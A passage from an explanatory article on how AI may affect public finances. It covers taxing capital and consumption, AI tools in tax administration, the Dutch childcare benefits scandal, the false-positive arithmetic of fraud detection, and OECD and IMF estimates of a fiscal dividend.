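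The advice is less convincing if AI replaces workers on a large scale. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood (2025) suggest relying more on consumption taxes as wages shrink, and taxing AI systems themselves only if they come to produce most of the economy's value and use a growing share of its resources. Consumption taxes have a particular advantage for Europe because much of the profit from AI will go to American companies whose owners pay tax elsewhere, whereas value-added tax applies where the customer lives. However, these taxes take a larger share of income from poorer households, which spend more of what they earn.

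HuffPost Greece (2026) reports that the recommendations Snabe gave Commission President von der Leyen on 30 November include proposals to reform taxation and the welfare state.

A higher share of income for capital need not reduce revenue. Take an economy with an output of €100, of which €65 goes to wages and €35 to capital, and suppose that governments collect 40 percent of wages and 20 percent of capital income:

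0.40 × 65 + 0.20 × 35 = €33

If capital's share rises by 5.5 points, as in the IMF's UK simulations, revenue from the same output falls to €31.90. But output in those simulations also grows by about 10.6 percent, which brings revenue to €35.30. That is more than before, although revenue has grown more slowly than the economy. Revenue would fall below its original level only if output grew by less than about 3.4 percent, or if much of the new capital income escaped tax.

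### AI in tax offices

France has used AI to raise tax revenue. Owners of swimming pools there pay higher property taxes, and some don't declare their pools. The tax authority tried software from Google and the consultancy Capgemini that looks for pools in aerial photographs and compares them with property records. By August 2022, it had found more than 20,000 undeclared pools, worth about €10 million in tax, in nine of the country's roughly 100 *départements*, The Guardian reported. Officials checked the results, which was important because an earlier version had been wrong about 30 percent of the time, sometimes mistaking solar panels for pools.

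Using machine learning to choose whom to audit could bring in more tax. *Refining Public Policies with Machine Learning* (Marco Battaglini and colleagues, 2022) describes a program trained on past Italian tax audits. Replacing the least productive 10 percent of audits with ones the program selected would have raised detected evasion by as much as 38 percent, and the money recovered by 29 percent. These estimates come from past data, and no tax office had yet used the program to choose its cases. Evaders might also change their behaviour once they knew how it selected them.

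Neither example provides much evidence about customs or procurement, where the Dublin paper also recommends using AI. The examples do show that the gains are easiest to measure when an official can check the AI's answer, such as whether a garden has a pool.

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows what can go wrong. During the 2010s, the Dutch tax administration wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud or serious error. It demanded that many repay their entire childcare benefit, often tens of thousands of euros, over small mistakes such as a missing signature. Families lost their homes and went into debt. From 2013, the administration used a self-learning program to score applications for risk, based partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The Dutch data protection authority later ruled that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. The government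 resigned over the affair in January 2021.

People were involved at every stage. Officials reviewed the highest-scoring applications, but the program didn't show why a score was high, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). Officials and courts also insisted on full repayment for years. The Dublin paper's call for human judgement is therefore right but not enough. Officials need to see the reasons for a score, applicants need a quick way to challenge it, and penalties need to be proportionate to the mistake.

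Even an accurate program will accuse many innocent people when fraud is rare. Suppose 500,000 families claim a benefit and 1 percent of them cheat. A program flags 80 percent of the cheats and only 5 percent of the honest families:

| | Families | Flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cheating | 5,000 | 4,000 |
| Honest | 495,000 | 24,750 |

About 86 percent of the flagged families are honest. The program is still useful because checking 28,750 files is much cheaper than checking 500,000, but it becomes dangerous when an office treats a flag as evidence. Governments that try the IMF's suggestions should therefore count wrongful accusations as carefully as extra revenue.

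### Is a fiscal dividend within reach?

The fiscal dividend in the headline of OECD head Mathias Cormann's Euronews article is plausible, because higher productivity increases tax revenue and makes existing debt smaller relative to the economy.

The OECD estimates that a surge in productivity that also increased employment would lower public debt across its member countries by 10 percentage points, from the roughly 150 percent of output it expects in 2036. It shared the estimate with Reuters, according to The News' *What AI windfall?*. Debt is about 110 percent of output now, so even then it would rise by about 30 points instead of 40.

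The 10 points look reasonable given the OECD's estimates for the United States in *Miracle or Myth*. They imply that output would be about 4 to 9 percent higher after ten years, and that a debt of 150 percent of GDP would shrink to between 144 and 137 percent just because the economy was larger. But the OECD assumed that employment would rise, and the evidence so far doesn't establish that it will. If AI instead puts people out of work, governments will collect less tax on wages and pay more in benefits.

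For the euro area, the IMF's 1 percent estimate implies a smaller dividend. Once firms have invested more in response, output would be about 1.5 percent higher after five years. Governments collect around 46 percent of output, so they would gain:

0.46 × 1.5 ≈ 0.7 percent of GDP a year

Governments would keep all of this money only if their spending didn't rise too. Public salaries and many pensions tend to follow private wages, so some of the money would go to them. The IMF wants most euro area budgets to improve by about 3 percent of GDP by 2031, and even the full amount would cover less than a quarter of that.

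Other forecasters are also cautious. Tuoi Tre News' *AI boom will be no free pass for debt-laden major economies* reports that the ratings agency S&P assumes no major effect on public finances before the end of the decade. It also reports that, of three economists who made projections for the United States, two expected debt to keep rising in their best case, but more slowly, and one saw little change. One of the economists, the fund manager Idanna Appio, called productivity "like magic" for public finances but thought American fiscal problems were well beyond what it could fix.

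All these estimates could prove too low if AI speeds up research or replaces experts within a few years, but governments would still have to pay before they saw the gains. *EU faces AI reckoning, Eurogroup president warns* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that Eurogroup president Pierrakakis said in a speech on 1 December that AI required heavy spending on data centres, chips and power networks before many of the gains arrived. Retraining also costs money at once and takes a year or more to show results. A finance minister who counts on AI's gains in next year's budget would be borrowing against money that has not yet arrived.
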